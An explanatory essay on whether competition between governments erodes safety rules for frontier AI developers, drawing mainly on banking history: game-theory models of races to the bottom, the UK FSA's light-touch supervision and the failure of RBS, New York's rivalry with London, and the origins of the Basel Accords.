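# Does competition between jurisdictions erode safety standards for advanced AI?

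## How governments compete on rules, and how to tell whether safety suffers

Regulatory competition happens when governments set rules partly to attract or keep firms that could operate elsewhere. Economists and lawyers have studied it for decades in company law, tax, environmental protection and, above all, banking. It now matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to write safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these rules concern a developer's safety framework, its written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The same governments also want the developers' investment and technology, and a developer can threaten to build or launch somewhere else. Bankers have made similar threats for about fifty years. Governments weakened some bank rules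 and kept others, so finance provides the best available record of how such threats affect regulation.

Ringe (2016), in *Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets*, describes three steps in regulatory competition. The law must allow firms to choose between jurisdictions, firms must use that choice, and governments must change their own rules in response. The firms' part is called regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or relabelling an activity so that a weaker rule applies to it. Firms can do this without crossing a border. When a 2010 American law gave savings associations (small mortgage lenders) a new national supervisor, about 35 of the 600 tried to escape it within a year, some by becoming credit unions and others by swapping a national licence for a state one. Ringe distinguishes offensive competition, where a government loosens a rule to attract firms, from the more common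 defensive kind, where it loosens a rule because firms are leaving.

A race to the bottom occurs when rival governments each loosen rules until all have weaker rules than any of them would choose if they could agree. The standard example is Delaware. American states must recognise one another's company charters, so they competed for incorporations by offering terms that suited managers, and Delaware won. In a race to the top, rivalry, imitation or market pressure moves governments toward stricter rules. The standard example is California, whose car-emission limits other governments followed because carmakers needed to keep their Californian buyers. *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation* (Genschel and Plümper, 1997) uses the political scientist David Vogel's labels for the two patterns, the "Delaware effect" and the "California effect".

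Neither label settles whether the result is good. Scholars still argue over whether Delaware's corporate law harms or benefits shareholders. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, distinguishes looser environmental rules from worse ones, since rules that were too strict to begin with can become looser without becoming worse.

Strict rules can also spread without any action by other governments. A company that sells in a large, strict market may follow that market's rules worldwide because making one compliant product is cheaper than making several versions. This is called the Brussels effect, after the city where the European Union makes its laws. Radaelli's 2004 article *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* describes the mechanism without using the name, in German and American corporations that ran their plants in developing countries to the environmental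 standards they followed at home. Rules don't spread this way if companies can cheaply make a separate version for the strict market or do without that market.

Competition between companies is easily confused with competition between governments. A developer that cuts its testing short because a competitor is about to release a model has weakened safety, but no government has changed a rule. Regulatory competition occurs when officials loosen, delay or drop a rule because they fear that their companies, or their country, will fall behind.

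Much of the evidence comes from banks, whose capital absorbs losses and gives owners a reason to be careful. Suppose a bank makes loans of 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 of capital from its shareholders. If loans worth 5 go bad, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If loans worth 12 go bad, the shareholders lose all 8 and somebody else, usually a deposit insurance fund, has to cover the other 4. The capital ratio is capital as a share of assets weighted by risk, so a risky loan counts for more than a safe bond. Dell'Ariccia (2016), in *Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union*, illustrates the effect on owners' choices with three invented investments: a safe one that doubles the money nine times in ten, one that returns 3.1 times the money half the time, and a gamble that returns 8.5 times the money with a chance of 15 percent. The safe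 investment has the highest expected return, 1.8 against 1.55 and 1.275. But owners who have put in nothing keep the surplus when a bet succeeds and lose nothing when it fails. If depositors are owed only their money back, the gamble is worth 1.125 to such owners and the safe investment only 0.9. On the same assumption, owners give up the gamble once their own money reaches about 21 percent of the funding, and they choose the safe investment above 37.5 percent. Because the numbers are invented, these thresholds are not a guide to what real ratios should be, but they show why thinly capitalised banks take risks at other people's expense. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than insured depositors do, so banks see capital as a cost, and a government can favour them by lowering it.

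### A two-country example

Two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for the same industry. If both choose the same rules, no business moves. If only one is lax, it wins business worth 3 and the strict country loses 3. Each country with lax rules also causes harm of 4, half at home and half in the other country (a spillover).

If B is strict, A gets 0 by being strict too and 3 − 2 = 1 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets −3 − 2 = −5 by being strict, because it loses the business and still suffers B's spillover, and −2 − 2 = −4 by being lax. Lax is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up at −4, with no net gain in business, when both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

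| | Half the harm falls abroad | All the harm falls at home | Half abroad, and a strict country charges a lax one 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One lax, one strict | lax 1, strict −5 | lax −1, strict −3 | lax −1, strict −5 |
| Both lax | −4 each | −4 each | −4 each |
| Stable outcome | both lax | both strict | both strict or both lax |

If all the harm falls at home and everything else stays the same, a country that is lax alone gets 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than 0. Against a lax rival, strict rules give −3 and lax rules give −4. Strict rules are therefore best for both countries, and they need no treaty. In general, a government gains from laxity when the business it wins is worth more than the harm that falls at home. With these numbers, the race starts as soon as more than a quarter of the harm falls abroad.

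In the half-and-half split, a strict country could also charge a lax one 2 for market access, meaning permission to do business in its jurisdiction, which a government can make conditional on meeting a standard. Being lax alone now brings 1 − 2 = −1, so if B is strict, A prefers to be strict. If B is lax, A faces no charge either way and still prefers being lax, which brings −4, to being strict, which brings −5. Two strict countries therefore stay strict and two lax countries stay lax, so the outcome depends on where they start. This holds only if the charge is a pure loss, such as business that the lax country's firms must forgo. If the strict country collected the 2 as income, it would get −3 against a lax rival instead of −5, and each country would do better being strict whatever the other did.

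The example assumes that strict rules have no downside except business lost to the rival, and that everybody knows how large the harm is. The second assumption matters a good deal for new technologies. If all the harm falls at home but officials count only half of it, perhaps because they doubt the danger or expect to leave office before it occurs, they weigh a harm of 2 against business worth 3. Both countries then choose lax rules again, even without spillover. Holzinger argues more broadly that, in environmental standards, different circumstances produce different games, and a remedy that suits one may do nothing for another.

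### Why lax rules spread, and when they do not

Formal models of bank regulation mostly predict the bad outcome in the first column. In *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006), each national regulator cares about both the stability and the profits of its own banks. Dell'Ariccia explains that two effects push standards down. Tighter rules at home make the neighbour's banks safer, because banks deal with each other across borders, but the home regulator gets no credit for that. Tighter rules also handicap home banks against foreign ones, which matters a great deal to the regulator. The 2 and the 3 in the example are crude versions of these effects. In Viral Acharya's 2003 model, regulators also choose how generously to rescue insolvent banks, and capital standards again end up too low. This extra choice suggests that governments may agree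 on one rule and go on competing through another.

In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, a common regulator solves the problem because it counts the harm on both sides of the border. But a single standard fits some countries badly, so the model predicts that countries will pool their rule-making when their banking systems are closely linked and much alike. When only some countries agree to tighten their standards, the others have less reason to join, because they already benefit from some of the extra safety and can undercut the members.

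In the most recent of these models, competition lowers standards only in some cases. *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres* (Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis, 2024), a Bank of England staff paper, studies two regulators who weigh growth against stability differently. Some banks would really move and others are bluffing, but the regulators cannot tell which. If one regulator cares much more about growth, the other lets it have the mobile banks, and both set the rules they would have set without competition. If the two have similar priorities, both may cut standards to win the mobile banks. Giving a growth target to the more cautious regulator therefore loosens rules in both countries, while giving one to the regulator already pursuing growth does not. This matters in practice because regulators in London, Hong Kong and Singapore all have a formal duty to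 support their financial centre's competitiveness.

Cañón Salazar and colleagues conclude that no race to the bottom occurs, meaning that no regulator lowers its standard to the level banks would choose for themselves. Both regulators can still set lower standards than they would without a rival, and that is the comparison that matters to the people who bear the risk.

In *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, Haufler and Maier (2017) model how competition could raise standards instead. After the 2008 financial crisis, several countries went beyond the agreed international minimum, which the other models struggle to explain. In Haufler and Maier's model, banks differ in how well they monitor the firms they lend to, and borrowers cannot see which banks are good. A higher capital requirement drives out the weakest banks, so borrowers trust the remaining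 banks more and pay more for their loans. At low levels of regulation, a stricter country can therefore gain market share. Governments in the model also care about taxpayers and consumers as much as about bank profits. Together, these assumptions lead countries to compete by raising standards.

Their example is Switzerland, which set a core capital ratio of 10 percent for its largest banks when the international rule was heading for 7. The Swiss share of European bank lending rose from under 4 percent in 2008 to 6.5 percent in 2015. This is suggestive at best, because the Swiss franc rose strongly in those years, which by itself raises the Swiss share of any total counted in a common currency. In this model, a race to the top leaves standards higher than the two countries would choose together, because each country's strictness pushes weaker banks, and the cost of their failures, onto its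 neighbour, and lending falls in both. The question for any other industry is whether customers will pay more for a product because the rules behind it are strict.

Genschel and Plümper supply the theory for the market-access column. For cases with more than two countries, they also ask how many must be strict before strictness benefits them. Their cautionary example is a European attempt to tax savings. In February 1989 the European Commission proposed that every member state withhold a 15 percent tax on interest income. Germany had introduced its own withholding tax that January, but decided in April to abolish it after savers moved record sums into tax-free assets abroad. Belgium cut its rate from 25 percent to 10 in 1990 to stop money moving to Luxembourg. When Germany tried again in 1993, it raised 11 billion marks instead of the 24 billion it had expected.

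Savings accounts are easy to open anywhere, so a tax deal without Luxembourg, and perhaps without Switzerland, was worth little. Each country that joined would also have made the remaining havens more profitable. International lending was different, because no large bank could give up New York, London and Tokyo together. Genschel and Plümper argue that a small group of strict countries could therefore start a capital agreement, and that each new member made staying out less attractive. Once enough countries join, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which every country is willing to be strict if enough others are. Governments can put more pressure on outsiders through equivalence, which means accepting another jurisdiction's rules as an adequate substitute for their own, because they can later withdraw that acceptance.

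Ringe argues in favor of competition between jurisdictions, borrowing Friedrich Hayek's phrase "discovery procedure". Nobody knows the best rule in advance, but if jurisdictions try different ones and firms can choose between them, officials learn which rules work and drop those that only add cost. A single world standard would end this learning, and if the standard were mistaken, every country would make the same mistake at once. Ringe also cites the legal scholar Roberta Romano's argument that common capital rules lead banks to behave alike, so that one shock hits them all together.

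This is a serious argument, but Ringe accepts that it has a clear limit. Competition helps governments find good rules when the people who choose the rules also bear the consequences. When a bank fails in a lax financial centre, people in other countries pay, though they never chose that centre's rules. Ringe therefore wants a credible international procedure for winding up failing banks that makes their own investors bear the losses. In the example, he wants to reduce the harm of 4 to bystanders, after which he would happily let governments compete. How much this helps elsewhere depends on whether anyone can make the firm that caused the losses bear them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold have built a model for AI regulation.

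*Regulatory Arbitrage and the Efficiency of Banking Regulation*, by Boyer and Kempf, describes another kind of damage, which is neither a race to the top nor a race to the bottom. A regulator whose banks cannot leave can offer different terms to well-run and badly run ones. Once banks can choose their regulator, rival regulators undercut each other until they all offer every bank the same contract. The rules may not look lax on paper, but supervisors can no longer treat a reckless bank differently from a careful one.

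All these models assume that firms move and that governments notice. Radaelli doubted both in his 2004 review of the evidence. Studies of environmental rules found that regulation barely affected where companies built plants. Governments showed little interest in long races to the bottom, even in the European single market, where conditions favoured them. A comparison of bank regulation in Britain and Germany found that domestic factors mattered more than foreign competition. Large parts of global business regulation spread because officials copied models they admired. Much of the review concerns factories, which are harder to move than money. Even so, it gives reason not to treat looser rules in two countries as evidence of a race until someone has shown how competition led to them.

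### Four questions for every case

One test is whether a company could move the activity abroad or withhold it. People in the industry will nearly always say it could. A year after the European Union capped bankers' bonuses, 90 percent of senior staff in British finance said they were considering or willing to move abroad, but observers saw no wholesale shift of jobs. HSBC has reviewed the location of its headquarters every few years since 1992, and had still not left London when Ringe wrote. Meanwhile, banks were quietly booking some short-term lending through foreign subsidiaries to escape a British levy on their balance sheets. This suggests looking for the part of the business that is easy to move. A company can also keep a product out of a strict country without moving anything. Users there then lose the product, even if no rival country gains jobs.

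One test is whether officials cited rivals when they changed the rules. The theory holds only if governments respond to one another, and those responses should leave traces in speeches, consultation papers and the legal reasons given for a change. British officials opposed the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses by pointing to New York, Singapore and Hong Kong, but the cap became law anyway. A complaint about competitiveness is therefore weak evidence unless a change in the rules follows it. Politicians also cite rivals to justify what they already wanted to do, so documents written before a decision deserve more weight than speeches made after it.

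Governments can compete by changing the law, how it is supervised, or when it takes effect. Even those that have signed up to the same text can compete by using the discretion it leaves them. A Luxembourg promotional website boasted that its legislators had "skillfully taken advantage of the margins for manoeuvre" in European directives. Supervisors can go further without any change to the text, through light-touch regulation, which relies on broad principles and the firm's own management and involves little intervention. A delay is the mildest of these changes if the rule then takes effect as written. Repeated often enough, though, delay amounts to repeal, and a firm that can schedule its riskiest activity before the rule takes effect benefits as if there were no rule.

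Governments may weaken or delay a rule for reasons other than competition with each other. Companies that could never leave may have lobbied well at home. Officials in several countries may have come to believe, say, that markets regulate themselves, and loosened their rules together without fearing competition from one another. A rule may also depend on unfinished technical standards, in which case it would have been delayed even if the country had no rivals. One way to separate these explanations is to look at which parts of a rule were relaxed. If governments relaxed the requirements on activities that could move abroad and kept them on activities that could not, rivalry is a good explanation. If they relaxed everything, or mainly what mattered to firms with nowhere else to go, the cause is more likely domestic.

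## London and New York before the 2008 financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the same international banks did business in London and New York, and officials in each city compared their rules with the other's. Supervision was lighter in London, and British ministers advertised this as an advantage. After several British banks collapsed, the UK regulator published an unusually frank account of its own work, so there is better evidence of officials' reasoning in this case than in most.

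### How Britain came to supervise lightly

In 1997 Britain's new Labour government decided to move bank supervision from the Bank of England to a single regulator for the whole financial industry, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave the FSA four objectives: confidence in the financial system, public understanding of it, consumer protection and less financial crime. Parliament added financial stability only in 2010. The FSA also had to "have regard" to several other matters, including managers' responsibility for their own firms and the desirability of maintaining Britain's competitive position. Such a duty is weak because the regulator must consider the matter but may decide against it.

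Ministers emphasised this point much more than the Act did, as the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) shows. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then finance minister, launched a plan to reduce inspections by all regulators and promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was holding back innovation. Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, wrote to Blair that the FSA was not heavy-handed. He pointed out that it had only six people supervising HSBC, a fraction of what American regulators would use for a bank of that size. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object.

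This letter is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything officials said after the crisis, because McCarthy wrote it before anything had gone wrong and presented thin staffing as an achievement by comparing it with America's. It shows that the regulator expected the prime minister to be pleased by the low numbers, but it does not prove that rivalry caused them, since the HSBC team was already that small.

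The FSA's method relied on each firm's own managers. Supervisors scored a firm by multiplying the harm its failure could do by the probability of failure, and paid more attention to firms with higher scores. They judged the probability largely by looking at the firm's internal controls, and seldom examined its loans themselves. When they found a weakness, they usually asked the managers to fix it and took their word that it was fixed. They did not think it was their job to question a bank's strategy. In 2006 the FSA added a "regulatory dividend", which promised lower capital requirements, fewer reviews or less follow-up to firms that cooperated and seemed well run. Supervisors could therefore end up checking a bank's claims less because its managers were convincing.

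According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009), the FSA had received about 51,700 applications since 2001 for approval to hold responsible posts in finance. It investigated 616 of them closely and refused four, while 75 applicants withdrew. It checked for dishonesty but not for competence, because the industry had argued that firms should judge competence themselves. Only one of the 61 major topics the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks.

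### Royal Bank of Scotland

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) is one example of this approach. By the end of 2007, it employed 226,400 people in more than 50 countries. The table below shows how many FSA staff supervised it. In February 2007, the FSA merged this team with the one for Barclays, another large British bank, so the 2007 and 2008 figures are half of the joint team.

| Date | FSA supervisors for RBS | What was happening |
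|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 | The FSA identifies the bank's commercial property lending as a key risk |
| October 2006 | 7.5 | RBS receives a regulatory dividend |
| September 2007 | 5 | RBS is bidding for ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank |
| October 2007 | 4.5 | RBS and its partners complete the purchase |
| October 2008 | 7 | RBS fails |
| June 2011 | 23 | The FSA has reformed its supervision |

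In 2005 supervisors at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) considered limiting RBS's commercial lending, but decided that growth was a matter for the bank's directors. By 2007 they had cut the list of problems that RBS had to fix from 42 to 16. For part of that year, one person covered the investment banking of both RBS and Barclays. The FSA held 511 meetings with RBS between 2005 and the bank's failure, but rarely challenged its managers.

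Buying ABN AMRO was RBS's worst decision. The information RBS received from ABN AMRO before the purchase amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". The law did not require the FSA's approval, and the FSA did not adequately assess the risks. But it paid close attention to which country's regulator would be in charge if Barclays, a rival bidder, won. In 2012 the Treasury Committee concluded in *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* that the FSA could and should have stepped in. RBS ran out of money in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to save it. By December 2011 the shares the government received in return were worth about £20 billion.

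The FSA's reviewers recalculated RBS's end-2007 capital ratio using the stricter definitions that regulators adopted after the crisis. The result was about 2 percent, while the new rules would require at least 9.5 percent for a bank like RBS in normal times. Under those rules, RBS could not have paid dividends from 2005 onwards or launched its bid.

The rules that allowed this were international standards, which governments had agreed through the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, and other countries' banks had the same latitude. Britain could have required more than the minimum, but the FSA's directors thought it politically unacceptable to "gold plate" an international standard. Rivalry can therefore lower safety even when no country undercuts the agreed rule, because each is afraid to exceed it. Staffing levels, by contrast, were not set by international agreement, and the FSA assigned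 only four and a half people to one of the largest banks in the world.

### New York looks to London

Congress had meanwhile tightened American rules by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act's most unpopular part, Section 404, requires managers to assess the controls behind their company's accounts and an outside auditor to check them. Foreign companies listed in New York must also comply, and business leaders complained that the law was driving these companies to London.

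Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York, and Charles Schumer, one of the state's senators, commissioned McKinsey & Company's *Sustaining New York's and the US' Global Financial Services Leadership* (2007). In its opening letter, they call American regulation "a thicket of complicated rules" and contrast it with Britain's streamlined principles. They warn that if the country does nothing, New York will be only a leading regional financial centre within ten years.

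Their most striking evidence concerned initial public offerings, in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time. In the first ten months of 2006, American exchanges' share of these sales, by value, was barely a third of what it had been in 2001. The European share had risen by 30 percent and Asia's had doubled. McKinsey accepted that part of the change was natural, since European and Asian markets had become large enough to serve their own companies. It blamed much of the rest on Section 404 and on the fear of American lawsuits and regulators. The consultants spoke to investor, labour and consumer groups, but relied heavily on interviews with more than 50 business leaders and surveys of about 300 other executives, who had an obvious interest in lighter rules.

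McKinsey had a better case in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Europe, and London in particular, earned 56 percent of the world's $52 billion in derivatives revenue. One reason McKinsey gave was that the FSA had been more willing than American regulators to let banks offset contracts with the same customer when calculating how much capital they needed. If a customer owes a bank 100 on one contract and the bank owes the customer 90 on another, offsetting them means the bank needs capital against 10 instead of 100. Many derivatives businesses had grown from nothing within ten years and could have settled anywhere, so a bank could choose the cheaper rule without closing an office. McKinsey also credited London's easier immigration rules, which helped banks hire mathematicians, and did not try to separate the two effects.

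American officials loosened some rules that year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, approved a less demanding standard for the audits under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It also stopped requiring foreign companies that used international accounting standards to restate their results under American ones. McKinsey had recommended both kinds of change, but the commission was already working on them when the study appeared. Neither change resembled London's light supervision of banks, and the act remained in force.

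### Why foreign companies stopped listing in New York

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009), in *Has New York become less competitive than London in global markets?*, tested the claim about listings using foreign companies that listed in New York and London between 1990 and 2005. Listings in New York could have fallen because a listing there had become less attractive, or because there were fewer foreign companies of the kind that had typically sought one. The researchers therefore estimated how many companies would be expected to list, given characteristics such as their size, and found no shortfall after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Foreign listings had also fallen on London's Main Market, where the American law did not apply. London's growth had come from its Alternative Investment Market, which serves small companies.

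Doidge and colleagues also compared the share prices of companies that had listed abroad with those of similar companies that had not. Investors paid more for companies with a New York listing, and the new law had not seriously reduced this premium. There was no premium for a London listing in any year. Companies raised more money at home and abroad after listing in New York, but not after listing in London. This is probably because investors trust a foreign company more when it has submitted to American disclosure rules and American courts. Haufler and Maier assumed the same effect in their model of banking, in which customers pay more because the rules are strict.

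The study's data end in 2005, but foreign companies did not have to comply with Section 404 until 2006. Companies could see the requirement coming, but the study could not show how they behaved once they were paying to comply. It also covered only listings, so it did not test McKinsey's argument about derivatives. Later work is consistent with the study's findings on listings, which were McKinsey's most dramatic illustration but the least mobile part of the business. According to *The Political Economy of Global Stock Exchange Competition* (2025), most companies cannot use regulatory arbitrage to obtain a prominent foreign listing, and new listings bring modern exchanges only marginal revenue.

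New York did not decline as the two politicians had feared, although Congress tightened financial regulation considerably in 2010. The Partnership for New York City, the city's main business lobby, still called New York the world financial capital in its *New Report* (2015), while warning that new regulations threatened the city's future. The city lost a net 50,000 financial jobs between 2000 and 2013, but that period includes two recessions and the financial crisis.

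### What British officials said after the crisis

Adair Turner became chairman of the FSA in September 2008, days before the worst of the crisis, so he could criticise its record without defending decisions of his own. In the FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009), he called "light touch", a phrase the FSA itself had never used, something of a caricature. But he agreed that the FSA had worked from a mistaken philosophy. It had believed that markets generally correct themselves, that a bank's managers are better placed than regulators to judge its risks, and that open markets protect customers better than product controls do.

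Turner told MPs in February 2009 that this philosophy had political support. Before the crisis, critics had attacked the FSA for being too intrusive, and speakers on both sides of the House of Commons had wanted it to do less. According to MercoPress' *UK banks and regulators point fingers to political sector* (2009), the MPs accused the FSA of supervising ten big banks and allowing five to collapse. In its own account of the hearings, the Treasury Committee found Turner's explanation plausible but did not accept it as an excuse. The committee wrote that Parliament had made the FSA independent, and that the FSA did not need politicians' permission to regulate properly.

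In a June 2009 speech, Turner said that regulators in many countries had thought too much about making their home markets attractive, and that safety had suffered. The FSA would therefore put less emphasis on London's competitiveness. He added that the crisis had been so expensive that only an extremely strong competitive advantage could have justified the risk. The Financial Transparency Coalition's *Confessions of the London regulator* (2009), a commentary by Tax Justice Network campaigners, quotes the *Financial Times* on the speech.

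The available figures support this. Financial services had paid more than £250 billion in British tax over nine years, or about £28 billion a year. By the end of 2011 the government's paper loss on RBS shares alone was about £25.5 billion, nearly a year of that revenue, and Turner thought the recession had cost much more. Britain would have lost only part of its financial industry by regulating more strictly, so lax regulation looks like a poor bargain even from a purely national point of view. The Tax Justice Network objected that Turner seemed to count only the damage to Britain, not the harm London's laxity had done to other countries.

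If Turner was right, Britain bore enough of the harm itself that strict rules were in its own interest, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. But British ministers saw jobs and tax revenue every year and believed the danger was small. A treaty with the United States would not have corrected that belief, and the two governments might well have agreed on rules that were too weak.

In 2011 the FSA's reviewers wrote that if its leaders had proposed higher capital requirements or limits on banks' growth before the summer of 2007, critics would almost certainly have accused them of harming London's competitiveness. The ministers' speeches make this believable, but it is a guess, because the FSA did not propose these measures then. The FSA also had a reason to spread the blame.

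### How much competition explains

The record of American banks is the main evidence against blaming the crisis on London's light-touch regulation. American examiners worked inside the largest banks and checked individual loan files. The FSA counted more than 30 staff from a single American agency on site at a bank of Citibank's size, and other agencies added more. Citibank's parent company still needed a government rescue, and American lenders had made the subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) that set off the crisis. This doesn't rule out competition between regulators as a cause, however, because some American lenders did shop for a regulator. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to a different federal supervisor in 2007.

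Several German banks owned by regional governments also needed rescuing after they bought American mortgage securities. Their owners were not competing with London for business, and the FSA was not responsible for the banks. One of the banks, SachsenLB, bought the securities through a vehicle in Dublin, so a more accommodating jurisdiction played some part in its case. But Dublin's light rules do not explain why a bank owned by the state of Saxony wanted the securities.

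Faith in markets was also widespread. Turner (2009), in *The Financial Crisis and the Future of Financial Regulation*, recalled that the International Monetary Fund said in April 2006 that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading credit risk among many investors. Regulators who believed this had a reason to relax oversight whether or not they feared foreign competition. A director of the FSA later told Turner that even perfect supervision of Northern Rock would have made almost no difference to the crisis if the regulatory philosophy had stayed the same.

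Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender whose depositors queued in the street to withdraw their savings in September 2007. It could not have taken its business to New York, so if fear of losing business had been the main reason for light supervision, the FSA should have been firmer with Northern Rock than with international banks. Instead, the FSA planned to wait three years between full reviews of the bank, against two for RBS, and held only eight of its regular supervisory meetings with it in more than two and a half years. Turner also told MPs that if the FSA had tried to restrain mortgage lending in 2004, people would have accused it of preventing ordinary buyers from owning homes, a complaint unrelated to foreign competition.

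Canada had the same international capital rules, a similar style of supervision and few supervisors for each bank, yet its banks came through the crisis much better. The FSA suggested two reasons. Canada limited banks' total borrowing relative to their capital, however risky the rules rated their assets, which restrained their trading. It also required government-backed insurance on mortgages with a deposit below 20 percent. Only about 2.5 percent of the Canadian mortgage market was subprime, against around 20 percent of new American mortgages at the peak in 2006. Canadian bankers had also made the competitiveness argument. In 1998 four of the largest banks wanted to merge into two so that they could compete abroad, but the finance minister refused.

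Canada kept stricter limits on its own, even though it is next door to the United States. Its experience suggests that the number of supervisors matters less than the RBS figures imply, because a fixed limit on borrowing works even when supervisors are few, too trusting or afraid to intervene during a boom.

The evidence suggests that competition with New York contributed to light supervision of banks in Britain but was not the main cause. It gave ministers a respectable reason to demand lighter supervision and made the FSA reluctant to exceed international standards. The belief that banks could manage their own risks mattered more, because it made pleasing the industry seem almost harmless.

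### The competitiveness duty is dropped and restored

The next government's Treasury agreed, arguing in a July 2010 consultation paper that excessive concern for competitiveness had helped make light-touch supervision the accepted approach. Parliament abolished the FSA in the Financial Services Act 2012 and divided its work between the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices how firms treat customers and markets. Neither inherited the FSA's duty to consider Britain's competitive position.

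Parliament revived the duty in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, after Britain had left the European Union and ministers wanted to show that the country could benefit from writing its own rules. Both regulators now have a secondary objective to support the international competitiveness of the British economy, particularly its financial sector, and its growth in the medium to long term. Neither regulator may sacrifice safety or consumer protection for this objective. But it is stronger than the old duty, because they must advance competitiveness as far as reasonably possible and report on what they have done.

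British regulators have since relaxed rules on pay. In October 2023 they abolished the European Union's cap on bankers' bonuses in Britain, which British officials had opposed from the beginning. They also had a safety reason, because the cap had encouraged banks to pay higher salaries, which are harder to cut in a bad year. Shortening the wait for bonuses was more clearly a concession to competition. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority cut the wait for the most senior bankers from eight years to four and presented the change as a way to improve competitiveness. In 2011 Turner had suggested making bank directors wait longer, so that they would lose more if their bank failed. The Prudential Regulation Authority has also postponed the last part of the international capital rules while it waits to see what the United States does.

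Political pressure has returned too. In November 2024 Rachel Reeves, as finance minister, told bankers that the rules written after the crisis had gone too far in trying to eliminate risk-taking. The regulators are in a stronger position than the FSA was in 2005, because British banks hold far more capital and Parliament has made safety their first duty. The Act also lets them pursue competitiveness only while "aligning with relevant international standards". This condition protects the public only as well as the standards do, and the standards in force in 2007 allowed RBS to operate with a capital ratio of about 2 percent.

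## The first Basel Accords: one capital standard and the ways around it

The rules that RBS satisfied in 2007 came from the Basel Committee, whose international capital standards are called the Basel Accords. An Accord has no legal force until countries adopt it. Nearly every country with international banks adopted the first one, which set a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent. Governments mostly kept to that number, but banks and regulators found many ways to weaken the standard through the rules for measuring risk.

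### From a failed German bank to a common ratio

On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had paid it Deutschmarks earlier that day but did not receive the dollars they were due in New York, where it was still morning. Bankers still call the danger that one side of a currency trade pays and the other does not "Herstatt risk" (*The Basel Committee, Basel I and Basel II*, 2007). Franklin National Bank in New York failed that October. At the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, created the Basel Committee, based at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

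According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, one of the Committee's early aims was to make sure no bank escaped supervision. In a 1975 paper, later known as the Concordat, the members divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between its home country and the host country. A foreign branch is legally part of its parent, so the home supervisor is responsible for its solvency. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, so the host supervises its capital. The members did not say how much capital either should have.

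They turned to that question after August 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt and other Latin American countries followed. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital. Congress had to approve extra money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors, and many members saw this as a bailout of the banks. In exchange for the money, Congress passed a law in 1983 requiring American regulators to enforce minimum capital levels and to press other governments to do the same. A year later the government had to rescue Continental Illinois, one of the country's ten largest banks.

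American bankers objected that stricter rules would help their Japanese competitors, who were expanding abroad with much less capital. Suppose, for illustration, that shareholders expect 15 percent a year and depositors 5 percent. A bank that funds a loan of 100 with 6 of capital and 94 of deposits pays 5.6 a year for the money, while a bank with 3 of capital pays 5.3. The difference of 0.3 is large in lending to big companies, where a bank may earn less than 1 percent over its cost of funds.

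In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on a common capital standard. Other governments could see that foreign banks wanting to do business in New York and London might have to meet it too. This was the market-access charge of the two-country example, and it came from two of Genschel and Plümper's three indispensable financial centres. Japan joined later that year, but its negotiators won a concession that let Japanese banks count as capital 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their large shareholdings in other companies. When Tokyo share prices collapsed after 1989, much of this capital vanished.

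The Committee published its proposal in December 1987, and the governors approved the Basel Capital Accord, now called Basel I, in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply. According to the BIS, the Accord was meant to make the international banking system more stable and to remove "a source of competitive inequality". It pursued stability only modestly, doing more to stop capital from falling further than to raise it. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, point out that the negotiators chose ratios close to what banks already had, so that most could comply without raising much new capital.

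### When regulators want a common rule

David Andrew Singer's *Regulating Capital* (2007) offers a theory of why regulators sometimes seek such agreements and sometimes refuse them. In this theory, a national regulator has to satisfy both the public, which wants a stable financial system, and the financial industry, which wants to compete with foreign firms. Legislators will interfere if either complains loudly enough. In quiet times, a wide range of rules satisfies both, so the regulator doesn't need foreign help. After a bank failure, voters want more safety and will no longer accept the laxest rules. The strictest rules become unacceptable when the home industry is losing business to foreign firms under looser ones. If both happen at once, there may be no national rule that satisfies everyone. An international standard then becomes attractive because it lets the regulator tighten rules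 at home while foreign competitors face tighter rules too.

By the mid-1980s, American regulators were in this position. So was the Bank of England, which had rescued a failing bank, Johnson Matthey Bankers, in 1984 and faced a growing Japanese share of lending in London. Japan's Ministry of Finance was under less pressure because its banks were gaining business and none had failed. The theory predicts that it would resist a common standard, and it did until Japanese banks' access to New York and London was at stake.

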